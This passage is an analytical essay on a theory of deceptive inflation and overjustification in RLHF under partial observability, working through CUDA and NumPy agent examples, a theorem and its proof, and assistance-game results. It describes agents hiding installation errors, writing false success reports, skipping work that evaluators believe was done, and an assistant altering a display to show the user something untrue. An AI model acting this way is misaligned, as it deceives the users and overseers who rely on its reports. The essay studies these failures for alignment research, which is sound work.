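Lang and colleagues found the same behaviour in simulation, where standard RLHF learned to use the verbose log at p_D = 0.1 and to skip NumPy at p_D = 0.9. When they varied p_D and r more widely, the results matched the formula except in four cases, where the program chose the verbose log although the theory predicted skipping. This is probably because the program could only add up fixed rewards for single states. To the evaluator, installing Python appears to be worth 1 + 5p_D if nothing follows it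 in the log, but only 1 if an error follows. A single fixed reward cannot match both values, and a compromise between them gives skipping a lower total than the evaluator would.

Emmons suggested that learning rewards for single states might help avoid overjustification, because the program could learn which part of a well-rated run was valuable and leave out the display. The program in the simulation learned such rewards but still chose the verbose log at p_D = 0.1. The evaluator gave the same feedback for a quiet success as for skipping, so the program could not learn from it that the quiet success was worth 5 more.

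### Trying something just to show that nothing is hidden

Overjustification can also mean attempting a task that the agent should have left alone. The CUDA example shows this when success is unlikely. Suppose that an attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, and that the evaluator is 90% sure of a hidden failure whenever the log reports only the drivers. With r = 1, the three main policies have these values:

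| After installing the drivers | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |

The agent should stop, because an attempt will probably fail. But stopping leaves the drivers-only log, which the evaluator values at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. A visible failure has a return of −4, so even an attempt that was certain to fail would look better to the evaluator. Standard RLHF therefore selects the attempt with honest logging. Nine times out of ten, the user gets an error message whose only use is to show that the agent did not hide a failure. The evaluator rates this policy correctly, but its true value is 3.5 lower than that of stopping.

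Two smaller examples in the paper have the same structure. In Example D.8, an agent can finish its task directly or pass through a harmful state first, and the evaluator cannot tell the two routes apart. Suppose the direct route is worth 3 and the harmful one −8, and the evaluator thinks them equally likely. The evaluator then values the direct route at −2.5. A longer third route is fully visible and worth 2, so standard RLHF selects it even though the direct route is worth more.

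The other is the random-start example, where an agent hid a bad start. With the rewards reversed, the agent accepts a lower return to reveal a good start. Suppose the good state is worth 10, the bad state −1 and the neutral state 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. After a good start, moving straight to the neutral state gives a return of 10, but the evaluator cannot rule out a bad start and so estimates the return at 4.5. Passing through the bad state gives only 9.1 but proves that the start was good, so standard RLHF selects that route.

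### Meeting the definition without informing anyone

In these examples, the evaluator ends up better informed about what the agent did. The definition does not require this. Consider the NumPy example again, now with p_D = 0.9:

| After installing Python | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy quietly | 3 | 2.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Install NumPy with a verbose log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
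| Skip NumPy | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The agent does not install NumPy, but the evaluator is fairly sure that it did. This is deceptive inflation, since E+ rises from 0 to 4.5 and observed value also rises. But E− falls from 0.25 to 0 and true value falls from 3 to 1, so the policy is also overjustification. Lang and colleagues mark both failures in their table of results, although their discussion of the example mentions only deceptive inflation.

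An agent that never installs NumPy brings E− to 0 without revealing anything to the evaluator. The evaluator underrated only the quiet success, which looked worth 5.5 instead of 6. This agent never produces that trajectory, so it drops out of the average. The verbose log also brings E− to 0, but the successes still happen and the evaluator rates them correctly.

An agent can even meet the definition by giving up a good option because it looks suspicious. In another version of the four-outcome choice in Example D.7, A is worth 4 and C is worth 2, but the evaluator cannot distinguish A from B, worth −20, or C from D, worth 1. If the evaluator thinks the outcomes in each pair are equally likely, A looks worth −8 and C looks worth 1.5. Aiming for D carries a small risk of ending in B, so standard RLHF selects C. Compared with choosing A, this lowers E− from 12 to 0.5 and reduces true value by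 2. The evaluator still does not know that A was available and safe.

The definition also sets no condition on observed value. In the CUDA case where success is unlikely, an agent could try to install CUDA without the drivers and log the inevitable error. This policy's true value is −5, lower than that of stopping after the drivers, and its E− is 0 instead of 5.4, so it meets both conditions. But its observed value is also −5, compared with −4.4 for stopping, so training on observed value would not favour it over the best policy.

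Emmons described the second condition as accepting a loss in order to reduce the underestimation. The formula does not require this purpose, so it covers any loss of true value that accompanies a fall in E−. We can tell whether an agent has really justified itself only by checking whether the good outcomes that the evaluator used to underrate still happen.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* uses a single number, J_obs − J, instead of the two labels and calls the gain from raising that number a deceptive advantage. By that measure, the verbose log at p_D = 0.1 has an advantage of 2.25 over the quiet installation, because the gap rises from −2.25 to 0. Yet the verbose log gives the evaluator an accurate view. Keeping E+ and E− separate produces some odd results, but it does distinguish an agent that corrects a mistake from one that creates a new one.

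### Length that evaluators like, and explanation that is worth its cost

The verbose log resembles a familiar problem with language models, which can earn higher ratings by writing longer answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a finding by Singhal and colleagues (2024) that a reward based only on an answer's length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), evaluators may prefer long answers because they seem thorough, even where a short answer would be better.

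Padding an answer to get a higher rating is usually not overjustification. If an evaluator takes the padding as a sign of careful work that the AI did not do, they overestimate the answer, so E+ rises. If they enjoy reading long answers, that enjoyment is part of the true return, so there is no error. In the NumPy example, the evaluator dislikes the long log, but it still raises their rating because it reports something true and valuable that they had doubted.

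A reward model trained to penalise length would not solve the problem either, because the penalty would apply equally to padding and to the one line in a log that shows whether the installation worked. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several reward models and found that an older one preferred verbose answers, while several newer ones penalised them. Developers had trained the newer ones on data chosen to remove the preference for length, and these models could prefer short wrong answers to correct ones.

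Some explanations are also useful enough to outweigh the annoyance they cause. Suppose the verbose log's annoyance subtracts 1 from its value, but the log adds 1.5 by saving work when something breaks later. A verbose success is then worth 5.5, and the verbose policy has a true value of 3.25, compared with 3 for the quiet one. The agent behaves as before, but the verbose policy is now optimal, so it no longer counts as overjustification.

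Whether an explanation is excessive therefore depends on what the true return includes. Filan pointed out that someone who worries about an AI system doing things wrong, and who has to design the next one, might welcome a system that works hard to keep them informed. Emmons agreed that overjustification is more a trade-off between being informed and getting the task done than a new danger. He also noted that a system early in training may need to reveal hidden parts of its work before evaluators can give it correct feedback. If the true return covers only the current task, it leaves out these later benefits, and some useful explanation will look excessive.

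### Trust and suspicion

The evaluator's attitude often decides which failures appear. With r = 1, standard RLHF selects the following policies:

| Task | Best policy | More trusting evaluator | More suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5 | Try, log errors | Hides errors (deceptive inflation) | Tries, logs errors (optimal) |
| CUDA, p = 0.1 | Stop after the drivers | Hides errors (both failures) | Tries, logs errors (overjustification) |
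| NumPy, p = 0.5 | Install quietly | Skips NumPy (both failures) | Uses a verbose log (overjustification) |

The threshold is p_H = 5/6 for the evaluator's suspicion in the CUDA rows and p_D = 0.3 for the evaluator's trust in the NumPy row. Hiding errors in the second row also counts as overjustification, because the evaluator underrated stopping after the drivers and the agent no longer does so.

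Suspicion works in the first row because the best policy never produces the suspicious log. An agent that tries CUDA and logs errors always leaves a success message or an error message. In the second row, the best policy produces the suspicious log every time, so the evaluator suspects an agent that did the right thing. Less suspicion doesn't help, because hiding errors always looks better than stopping. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, while a lucky success leaves a much better one. With p_H = 0.5, hiding errors has an observed value of −0.7 and stopping has −2.

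Filan described overjustification as a tax on caution, and Emmons agreed. In these examples, suspicion loses less true value than trust does. Using the verbose log loses 0.5, while skipping NumPy loses 2. In the unlikely CUDA case, trying openly loses 3.5, while trying and hiding errors loses 4.4. The suspicious evaluator also knows how badly things went, since E+ and E− are both 0 for the selected policy. But the loss from suspicion isn't fixed. In the four-outcome example, the evaluator would still reject A if A were worth 400 instead of 4 and B were worth −2,000.

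Accurate beliefs are hard to have because the right belief depends on the policy that training produces. Filan said that if he thinks the robot has an 80% chance of being deceptive, it will overjustify, and if he thinks the chance is 1%, it will deceive him. In the NumPy example, the evaluator's belief and the agent's policy can keep changing each other. When the agent always installs NumPy quietly, a Python-only log always means success, so the accurate level of trust is p_D = 1. At that level, skipping looks worth 6 and the quiet installation only 3, so further training with this evaluator produces an agent that skips. The accurate level of trust is now 0, which makes the verbose log look best. Once the agent uses it every time, the evaluator sees no more Python-only logs and can't check whether their suspicion is still justified.

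Emmons and his co-authors considered letting the evaluator choose a belief for its effect on training, which they called "strategically choosing B". In the CUDA example with p = 0.5, an evaluator could adopt a p_H of 0.9 whatever they actually believed. No choice of p_H or p_D works in the other two rows of the table.

Letting evaluators answer comparisons however they liked would not always help either. In the paper's Example D.4, an agent chooses among three options, and no set of answers can make standard RLHF prefer the best one. The best option looks the same as a worse one, but an attempt at the best option sometimes ends in the third, which looks different. If the evaluator favours the shared appearance, standard RLHF selects the worse option, because that option produces the appearance every time. If the evaluator favours the other appearance, standard RLHF selects the third option.

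## Why at least one of the two must appear

Each time standard RLHF selected the wrong policy in the examples above, the result was deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In Theorem 4.5, Lang and colleagues showed that this is no coincidence. Three conditions are enough to guarantee it:

- Observations are deterministic, so the same trajectory always looks the same.
- The selected policy, π_obs, has the highest possible observed value J_obs but not the highest true value J.
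- The reference policy, π*, has the highest possible J but not the highest J_obs.

Relative to π*, the policy π_obs must then exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

### The proof

For any single trajectory, the two errors satisfy

E+(τ) − E−(τ) = G_obs(τ) − G(τ)

If the trajectory looks better than it is, E+ equals the difference and E− is zero. If it looks worse, E+ is zero and E− equals the size of the difference, so subtracting E− from E+ gives the negative difference. If the evaluator is right, the difference, E+ and E− are all zero.

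Averaging over the trajectories that a policy produces gives the same equation for policies:

E+(π) − E−(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The selected policy π_obs looks better than π*, so its J_obs is higher. It is actually worse, so its J is lower. The difference J_obs − J, which equals E+ − E−, is therefore larger for π_obs than for π*. So π_obs must have a higher E+, a lower E−, or both.

If E+ rises, the policy exhibits deceptive inflation, because its observed value is also higher. If E− falls, the policy exhibits overjustification, because its true value is also lower.

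The algebra works for any two policies, as long as one looks better than the other but is actually worse. Deterministic observations are needed only for the earlier result that standard RLHF selects a policy with the highest J_obs.

The argument is easiest to follow when every answer is simply right or wrong. Suppose a language model answers 100 questions before and after training, and an evaluator accepts or rejects each answer:

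| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 60 | 55 |
| Right but rejected | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong but accepted | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong and rejected | 25 | 20 |

The evaluator accepts 75 answers instead of 65, but only 60 of all the answers are right, down from 70. Acceptances have risen by 10 while right answers have fallen by 10, and the evaluator's mistakes must account for the combined change of 20. It accepts 15 more wrong answers and rejects 5 fewer right ones. With the untrained model as the reference, this is both deceptive inflation and overjustification.

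The same sum works for the software examples. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.5, the error-hiding policy has J_obs = 4.5 and J = 3.0, a difference of 1.5. Its E+ is 1.5 and its E− is 0, so the identity holds. In the table below, which compares four selected policies with the best ones, the first two numbers in each row add up to the same total as the last two:

| Selected policy | Gain in J_obs | Loss in J | Rise in E+ | Fall in E− |
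|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5: hide errors | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9: try, log errors | 1.9 | 3.5 | 0 | 5.4 |
| NumPy, p_D = 0.1: verbose log | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| NumPy, p_D = 0.9: skip NumPy | 2.75 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.25 |

These are all averages, so a selected policy may make some overrated trajectories rarer if it makes others common enough to outweigh the drop. One error may even move the "wrong" way; for example, E− can rise if E+ rises by more.

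### The problem with ties

The third condition rules out cases where the best policy looks exactly as good as the selected one. In a made-up example of such a case, an agent chooses between two actions that produce the same observation. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and the evaluator is certain that the agent took the better action.

| Action | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
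| Worse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both actions have the highest possible J_obs, so standard RLHF may select either. The worse action is not overjustification, because E− stays at 0. It counts as deceptive inflation if the definition requires J_obs to be at least as high as the reference's (≥), but it meets neither definition if J_obs must be strictly higher (>). The strict version arguably fits the idea of an incentive better, since training does not favour the worse action over the other.

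In their appendix, Lang and colleagues apply the strict version of the definition. But Theorem D.3, as stated there, has only the first two conditions, so it allows ties. Their proof shows only that π_obs looks at least as good as π*, then uses a lemma that requires it to look better. (The proof also reverses the inequality between the two true values, which is just a slip.) Under the strict definition, the two-action example is therefore a counterexample to Theorem D.3. Adding the third condition fixes this. If π* does not have the highest J_obs, then π_obs must look strictly better, and the proof works.

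Some ties are coincidences. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5 and r = 1, hiding errors and logging them have the same observed value, 3.5, when p_H is exactly 5/6. Other ties result from the task itself, because two actions that reliably produce the same observation look equally good whatever the evaluator believes.

A tie can still meet one of the two definitions. Suppose the evaluator in the two-action example is only 90% sure that the agent took the better action. Both actions then look worth 0.9. The evaluator underestimates the better one by 0.1 and doesn't underestimate the worse one, so choosing the worse one counts as overjustification.

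### How much true value can be lost

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* restates the result as an inequality. It defines a policy's evaluation error as Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π), which is the same as E+(π) − E−(π). Then

Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs)

The gain in evaluation error is at least as large as the loss in true value, because it equals that loss plus the gain in observed value, which cannot be negative when π_obs has the highest J_obs. For the error-hiding CUDA policy, the gain in evaluation error is 1.5 and the loss in true value is 0.5.

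This version also holds for ties, as in the two-action example, where both sides equal 1. It does not separate the two errors, but the paper needs it only to work out how large a penalty for detected deception must be.

The inequality also puts a ceiling on the damage. Writing Δ in terms of the two errors and dropping the terms that only make the left-hand side smaller gives

J(π*) − J(π_obs) ≤ E+(π_obs) + E−(π*)

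The true value lost is at most the evaluator's overestimate of the selected policy plus their underestimate of the best one. If both are small, standard RLHF can't do much harm, even if the evaluator badly misjudges other policies. For the verbose NumPy log at p_D = 0.1, the overestimate is 0 and the underestimate is 2.25, so the loss can be at most 2.25. The actual loss is 0.5.

### Is the theorem just bookkeeping?

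The proof assumes almost nothing about people or what they can see, because the identity holds for any score used in place of the true return. Suppose a programmer rewards a cleaning robot for the weight of dirt it collects, and the robot learns to tip over plant pots and sweep up the soil. Its score rises while its true return falls, so the score must overrate this behaviour more, or underrate it less, than it does proper cleaning. This can happen without anyone forming a false belief or even watching the robot.

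This objection is right about the algebra. Apart from the problem with ties, the theorem follows from the definitions Lang and colleagues chose. Its substance comes from the claim that standard RLHF maximises J_obs and from the meaning of G_obs. The claim depends on the model of how evaluators choose and on unlimited data. G_obs is the return a person expects after seeing an observation, so an error in it, unlike an error in the weight of dirt, is an error in somebody's judgement.

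A policy that looks better to the evaluator than the best policy but is actually worse must therefore show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Lang and colleagues describe changes that raise either overestimation or underestimation error as misleading, and changes that lower either error as informing. Deceptive inflation misleads the evaluator in the policy's favour, while overjustification corrects an underestimate but gives up true value.

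Deceptive inflation and overjustification need different repairs. An agent that hides errors needs a log that always shows them, while one that uses a long, annoying log needs a less annoying way to show the same thing, such as a one-line success message. A theorem establishing only that the score was wrong would not distinguish the two problems.

If the evaluator considers only trajectories that could have produced the observation, as in the CUDA and NumPy examples, the observed return must lie between the lowest and highest true returns of those trajectories. With r = 1, the evaluator can value the drivers-only log at anything from −5 to 1. When only one trajectory can produce a log, the evaluator cannot misjudge its return, so the agent can gain undeserved credit only through ambiguous logs.

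The general theorem allows any beliefs, even absurd ones, so an evaluator could see everything relevant and still overestimate a policy by drawing the wrong conclusion. The connection is also looser for overjustification, because E− can fall without anyone learning anything. This happens with the agent that skipped NumPy, so the word "informing" fits that agent poorly, although it suits the verbose log.

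### Looking good and being the best

The theorem compares the selected policy with the best one. It does not imply that a bad policy looks better than it is, or that a policy that looks better than it is must be bad. Lang and colleagues show this in Example D.7, the choice among four outcomes. The evaluator cannot tell A from B, or C from D, and thinks each equally likely. They define the misleadingness of an outcome as G_obs − G, which is positive if the outcome looks better than it is and negative if it looks worse.

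The example has four versions, and two of them appeared earlier as separate cases. With numbers filled in, the full set looks like this:

| Returns of A, B, C, D | What can go wrong | RLHF selects | Its true value | Its observed value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, −20, 2, 1 | Aiming for D ends in B 1% of the time | C | 2 | 1.5 | A, worth 4 |
| 4, −20, 2, 5 | Aiming for D ends in B 1% of the time | C | 2 | 3.5 | D, worth 4.75 |
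| 4, 2, 1, 0 | Aiming for A ends in D 80% of the time | B | 2 | 3 | B, worth 2 |
| 4, 2, 1, 0 | Aiming for B ends in D 10% of the time | A | 4 | 3 | A, worth 4 |

In the first row, the selected policy is better than it looks but still the wrong choice, while in the third it is worse than it looks but the right choice. In one of the other two rows, the policy is worse than it looks and the wrong choice, and in the other it is better than it looks and the right choice.

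The first two rows differ only in the return of D. In both, standard RLHF selects C, because A looks like the disastrous B and aiming for D can end in B. But raising D's return from 1 to 5 changes C from underrated to overrated, because the evaluator now thinks C might be the excellent D. Lang and colleagues conclude that misleadingness does not by itself drive what training selects.

The theorem still holds in the rows where RLHF makes the wrong choice. The first of these rows shows overjustification, although the evaluator continues to underrate the selected policy. The second shows both failures, because E+ rises from 0.12 to 1.5 and E− falls from about 1.49 to 0.

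This makes the failures harder to detect. Suppose a developer checks a trained system carefully and finds that its work is better than the evaluators thought. That is reassuring, but the system may still have given up a much better policy that looked suspicious. Finding that the work is worse than they thought doesn't prove that a better policy was available either. To judge either case, the developer would need to know how well the best policy would have performed and how it would have looked to the evaluators.

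### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only when standard RLHF has selected a suboptimal policy, and it does not give the probability of that happening. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5, the outcome depends on whether the evaluator's suspicion passes a threshold. How often real training selects a suboptimal policy depends on the tasks and on what evaluators believe about them.

The result also doesn't show how serious the failure is. Hiding CUDA errors loses (1 − p) × r of true value. With p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.1, standard RLHF selects the error-hiding policy both when r = 0.01, where the loss is 0.005, and when r = 20, where the loss is 10. Both count as deceptive inflation. The size of E+ is not a reliable guide to the harm, since it is already about 2.25 when the loss is only 0.005.

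The theorem also doesn't predict which failure will appear, and a small change in the evaluator can alter the outcome. In the NumPy example, raising the evaluator's trust from just below 0.3 to just above it changes the result from overjustification alone to both failures.

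## The assumptions behind the result

The theorem covers any policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse. The claim that standard RLHF selects such policies depends on several further assumptions about evaluators, what they see, and training.

### Beliefs that do not depend on the policy

The theory so far assumes that the evaluator forms the same belief from the same log, whichever agent wrote it. In Proposition D.1, Lang and colleagues instead consider an evaluator who knows the policy and the environment exactly and reasons perfectly. For this evaluator, observed value equals true value, so the problem disappears.

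The argument is short. Write P(o | π) for how often policy π produces observation o, and P(τ | o, π) for the correct probability of trajectory τ given that policy and observation. Then

J_obs(π) = Σ_o P(o | π) Σ_τ P(τ | o, π) G(τ) = Σ_τ P(τ | π) G(τ) = J(π)

Correct beliefs, averaged over everything the evaluator might see, match how often each outcome actually happens. The evaluator can still misjudge single runs. Suppose the robot hand grasps the ball in half its runs and hovers in the other half. If the evaluator knows this, they value the picture of the hand over the ball at 1, which is 1 too low for every grasp and 1 too high for every hover. The average overestimate (E+) and the average underestimate (E−) are both 0.5, so they cancel. The result holds even with the camera switched off, because the evaluator could work out the policy's average return without it.

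Real evaluators know much less than this. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) looked at what a person needs to know to form accurate beliefs about what an AI assistant has done. If the assistant's policy is fixed, it is enough to know that policy and how the environment works. If the policy changes between rounds, it is enough to know the first policy and the rule that updates it. For a large neural network, that would mean predicting the outcome of training.

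A calibrated prior over possible policies also works, but it has to cover the policies that training will select. If 80% of the drivers-only logs an evaluator has seen concealed a failed CUDA installation, a p_H of 0.8 is accurate for agents in general. But when r = 1, this is below the threshold of 5/6, so standard RLHF selects an agent that hides its errors. Every drivers-only log from that agent conceals a failure, so a p_H of 0.8 is no longer accurate.

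Evaluators might learn from experience between rounds of training. In the AXRP interview, Emmons said that he and his co-authors had not yet analysed how training and beliefs might settle into an equilibrium. A simple calculation gives an idea of what could happen. Suppose that after each round the evaluators find out what the ambiguous logs really meant, and move their belief halfway towards the true share. Developers then retrain the agent on new comparisons. With r = 1, this gives:

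| Task | Belief in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Policy from round 3 on | True value | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5 | p_H = 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 | Try, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| CUDA, p = 0.1 | p_H = 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 | Try, log errors | −2.5 | 1 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5 | p_D = 0.9, 0.45, 0.225 | Use a verbose log | 2.5 | 3 |

The first two rounds produce deceptive inflation in every task, and the third round ends it. But in the second and third tasks the agent settles on overjustification, because it stops producing the ambiguous log that could correct the evaluators' suspicion. Even this outcome depends on evaluators finding out about hidden failures, which they often won't. If more trusting evaluators later replace them, training will favour deceptive inflation again.

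### Noisy but rational choices

The program turns choice frequencies into returns by inverting the sigmoid, so evaluators' mistakes have to follow that curve. The value of β, which describes how consistent the evaluators are, doesn't have to be correct. A wrong value multiplies every learned return by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Lang and colleagues accept that real people do not choose this way. They call the assumption optimistic because they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. This expectation is reasonable but not proven. For instance, an evaluator who always marked down logs without a clear success or error message, out of habit, would steer the CUDA agent towards honest logging when p = 0.5.

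On AXRP, Filan found it strange to infer the exact strength of a preference from how often people make mistakes. He suggested asking people to compare gambles instead. If someone is indifferent between a certain outcome and an even chance of two others, the value they place on the certain outcome is halfway between the values of the other two. This method needs weaker assumptions about mistakes, but it would not solve the problem of limited observation, because evaluators would still be judging what they believed had happened. The program would therefore still learn G_obs.

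No set of answers leads to the best policy in Example D.4, the three-option task described earlier. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose A is worth 0, B 1 and C 3, and B and C look the same. The agent can get A or B reliably, but an attempt at C ends in A 10% of the time. Trying for C is still the best choice, with an average return of 2.7.

However the evaluators answer, the program learns one score, x, for the appearance that B and C share, and another, y, for A. Choosing B scores x, choosing A scores y, and trying for C scores 0.9x + 0.1y. Because this is a weighted average of x and y, trying for C can never score higher than both other options. The best the evaluators can do is make x and y equal, so that all three options tie.

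The argument assumes only that evaluators' choices depend on what they see and that the program gives the same score to outcomes that look the same. It doesn't involve the sigmoid or evaluators' beliefs, so a more realistic model of human choice would not fix standard RLHF in this task.

### Observations without randomness

Real observations can be random. For example, an evaluator might read a random excerpt from a long log, so the same run looks good on one occasion and bad on another. Inverting the sigmoid then no longer gives the average observed return.

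Suppose a run looks worth 4 half the time and 0 the other half, depending on the excerpt. Its average observed return is 2. With β = 1, the program would draw these conclusions from two different comparisons:

| The other run always looks worth | Evaluators prefer the random run | Return the program infers for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% of the time | 1.05 |
| 4 | 26% of the time | 2.95 |

No single return fits both comparisons, so the result depends on which pairs the program uses. If it mostly compares this run with runs that look worth 0, it will rank this run below one that always looks worth 1.5. The selected policy may then not have the highest J_obs.

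The distortion from randomness is small when evaluators are very inconsistent. With β = 0.1, the first comparison gives a return of 1.98, which is almost right. The distortion disappears if the program also receives the excerpt that the evaluator read, because it can then learn a score for each excerpt instead of for the whole hidden run. A policy's average score is then J_obs plus a constant, as before.

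### Unlimited data and perfect optimisation

With a limited number of comparisons, chance can obscure a weak preference. In the CUDA example with r = 1 and p_H = 0.8, a hidden failure looks worth −3.8 and a visible one −4, so evaluators prefer the hidden failure 55% of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split with reasonable confidence would take about 400 comparisons of these two runs. With p_H = 0.5, evaluators prefer the hidden failure 88% of the time, and 20 comparisons would usually be enough.

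Limited data therefore makes the threshold between hiding errors and logging them less sharp, but a strong incentive to hide them remains. More data makes the program's estimate of G_obs more accurate, but G_obs is still the wrong target.

Training rarely finds the best policy for its objective either, but the theorem's conclusion can hold without it. Suppose p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.5, and an agent follows the best CUDA policy except that it hides a tenth of its errors. Its observed value is 3.6 and its true value is 3.45. Under the best policy, both are 3.5. This is already deceptive inflation, with an E+ of 0.15.

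Imperfect training can also prevent the failure. An agent that never tries the error-hiding command cannot learn to prefer it. Training that starts from a poor policy can do a lot of good before any harm appears. An agent that goes from stopping at once to installing the drivers and hiding CUDA errors raises its true value from 0 to 3.0, although it still falls short of the best policy. Emmons said on AXRP that how to arrange training so that the imperfect policies it produces are as good as possible is an open question.

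### Agents that write their own reports

Lang and colleagues assume that what evaluators see depends on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. They explicitly leave out cases such as an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the value is rising. The assumption excludes much of what current systems do. For example, a coding agent typically finishes by describing what it has done, and that description may be all the user reads.

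The model can accommodate such reports if the agent's message counts as part of the state. The theorem then applies as before, but unambiguous logs become much rarer. In the original CUDA example, only a real installation could produce a success message. Suppose instead that the agent writes the message itself and can also report success after a failure, for a return of −5. If the evaluator gives a success message a probability q of being true, its observed return is

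11q + (1 − q) × (−5) = 16q − 5

The evaluator believes error messages, so each is worth −4. After a failure, a false success message looks better than an honest error message whenever q is above 1/16, or about 6%. If q is below 1/16, even a true success message looks worse than an error message, so standard RLHF favours reporting failure every time. Honest reporting never scores strictly highest, whatever the evaluator believes. By contrast, when the agent could only suppress error messages, honest logging did score highest if the evaluator's suspicion was above 5/6.

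False reports also weaken the incentive to do the work. If the evaluator sees only a message, an agent that always reports success gets the same rating whether or not it installs CUDA.

### A reward model that can fit any return

The simulations by Lang and colleagues test the theory without this assumption, because their program could only add up rewards for single states.

The researchers replaced the human evaluator with a formula that gave exact choice probabilities, so there was no sampling error. The program went through a shuffled dataset, which contained 13.5 copies of each of the 28 pairs of trajectories, 300 times, making 113,400 training updates. The researchers then used value iteration, a standard method for known environments, to find the best policy under the learned rewards.

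The wider sweep kept p at 0.5 and varied the penalty r and the evaluator's belief. In the CUDA example, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the predicted threshold, p_H = 5/(5 + r). The NumPy example had the four mismatches described earlier, in which the agent used the verbose log instead of skipping NumPy.

The paper gives no reason for the mismatches, but the limits of state rewards are a possible cause. In the CUDA example, such rewards can match the observed returns for any p_H and r. Let a = p_H(5 + r), which is how much suspicion lowers the rating of an agent that stops after installing the drivers. The following rewards give the right total for all eight trajectories:

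| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Start | −a |
| Drivers installed | 1 |
| CUDA installed, with either command | 10 + a |
| Visible failure | a − 5 |
| Hidden failure | 0 |
| End | 0 |

For example, installing the drivers and then failing visibly gives −a + 1 + (a − 5) = −4. The rewards fit only because Lang and colleagues assumed, to keep the algebra simple, that the evaluator is equally suspicious of an empty log and a drivers-only log.

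In the NumPy example they cannot, as four of the observed returns show:

| | No attempt at NumPy | Visible NumPy failure |
|---|---|---|
| Without Python | 0 | −1 |
| With Python | 1 + 5p_D | 0 |

Installing Python adds 1 + 5p_D in the first column but only 1 in the second. If the program spread the resulting error evenly over these four trajectories, its score would be 1.25p_D too low for skipping NumPy and 1.25p_D too high for a visible failure after installing Python. Both errors favour the verbose policy, because half of its runs end in a visible failure. All four mismatches are in this direction. Incomplete training could also have contributed. Repeating the sweep with a program that scores whole trajectories would help separate the two explanations.

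The simulations suggest that the main result doesn't depend much on the assumption that the reward model is unrestricted. In the NumPy example, restricting the reward model moved the boundary between deceptive inflation and overjustification, but the agent still chose one of them.

### When the assistant has the same goal as the user

Standard RLHF also ignores evaluators' limited view. Belief-aware reward learning accounts for it by using the evaluator's belief matrix to work out true returns from their choices. But even a perfect version might not produce an assistant that always shows people as much as possible. Emmons and colleagues studied this possibility with assistance games, in which a user and an AI assistant receive the same reward. Only the user knows their preferences, and each may see things that the other cannot. The assistant does best by raising true value and gains nothing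 from merely looking good.

In one example, the assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user should not run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the user can run the experiment only when the installation has worked, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, whereas standard RLHF can favour hiding them.

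The researchers then asked whether such an assistant would ever interfere with what the user observes. They count an action as interference if another action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the user strictly more information. That is, someone with the more informative signal could always produce the less informative one from it by discarding details or adding noise, without knowing the true state.

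If the assistant has no private information, there is at least one optimal pair of policies in which it never interferes. The user can always ignore extra information, so receiving it need not make their decision worse. Emmons and colleagues found three situations in which an assistant may still have a reason to interfere.

#### Passing on what the assistant knows

Suppose ten CUDA versions are available and a user asks for a list of them. The assistant knows which are compatible with the user's other software, but it can only choose which versions to leave off the list. The best policy is to leave off the incompatible ones. The user can then pick any version that remains, without realising that the assistant has removed anything.

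Each removal counts as interference on its own, because a full list contains more information than one with arbitrary gaps. But if the user knows how the assistant decides what to remove, the user can also tell from the shorter list which versions are compatible. The paper therefore defines interference for whole policies as well as for single actions, and proves that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference at the policy level.

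The assistant also has no need to remove anything if it can send messages freely and the user understands them. Such messages help an assistant that shares the user's goal be open with the user, but standard RLHF can reward an agent for using them to make false reports.

#### Finding out what the user wants

In the second case, a user chooses between two computers for a job. Both use ordinary processors (CPUs), and the user slightly prefers one brand to the other. The assistant must later choose for the user between a CPU machine and one with graphics processors (GPUs), but doesn't know which kind the user prefers. It can alter the display to show one of the two CPU machines as a GPU machine, and learn from the user's choice.

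The right machine is worth 10 in the later job and the wrong one 0. If both preferences are equally likely at first, learning which one the user has raises the average value of that job from 5 to 10. The false display lowers the value of the first job by about 0.5, because the user can no longer choose their favourite brand. The trick therefore leaves the user better off overall, even by their own standards.

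Altering the display is harder to defend than shortening the list, because it shows the user something untrue. The example also depends on the user picking whichever machine looks better. The user could instead use the first choice as a code for the later preference, but the user and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand. If they can communicate freely, the assistant can ask about the preference and no longer has a reason to alter the display.

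#### Making the decision easier

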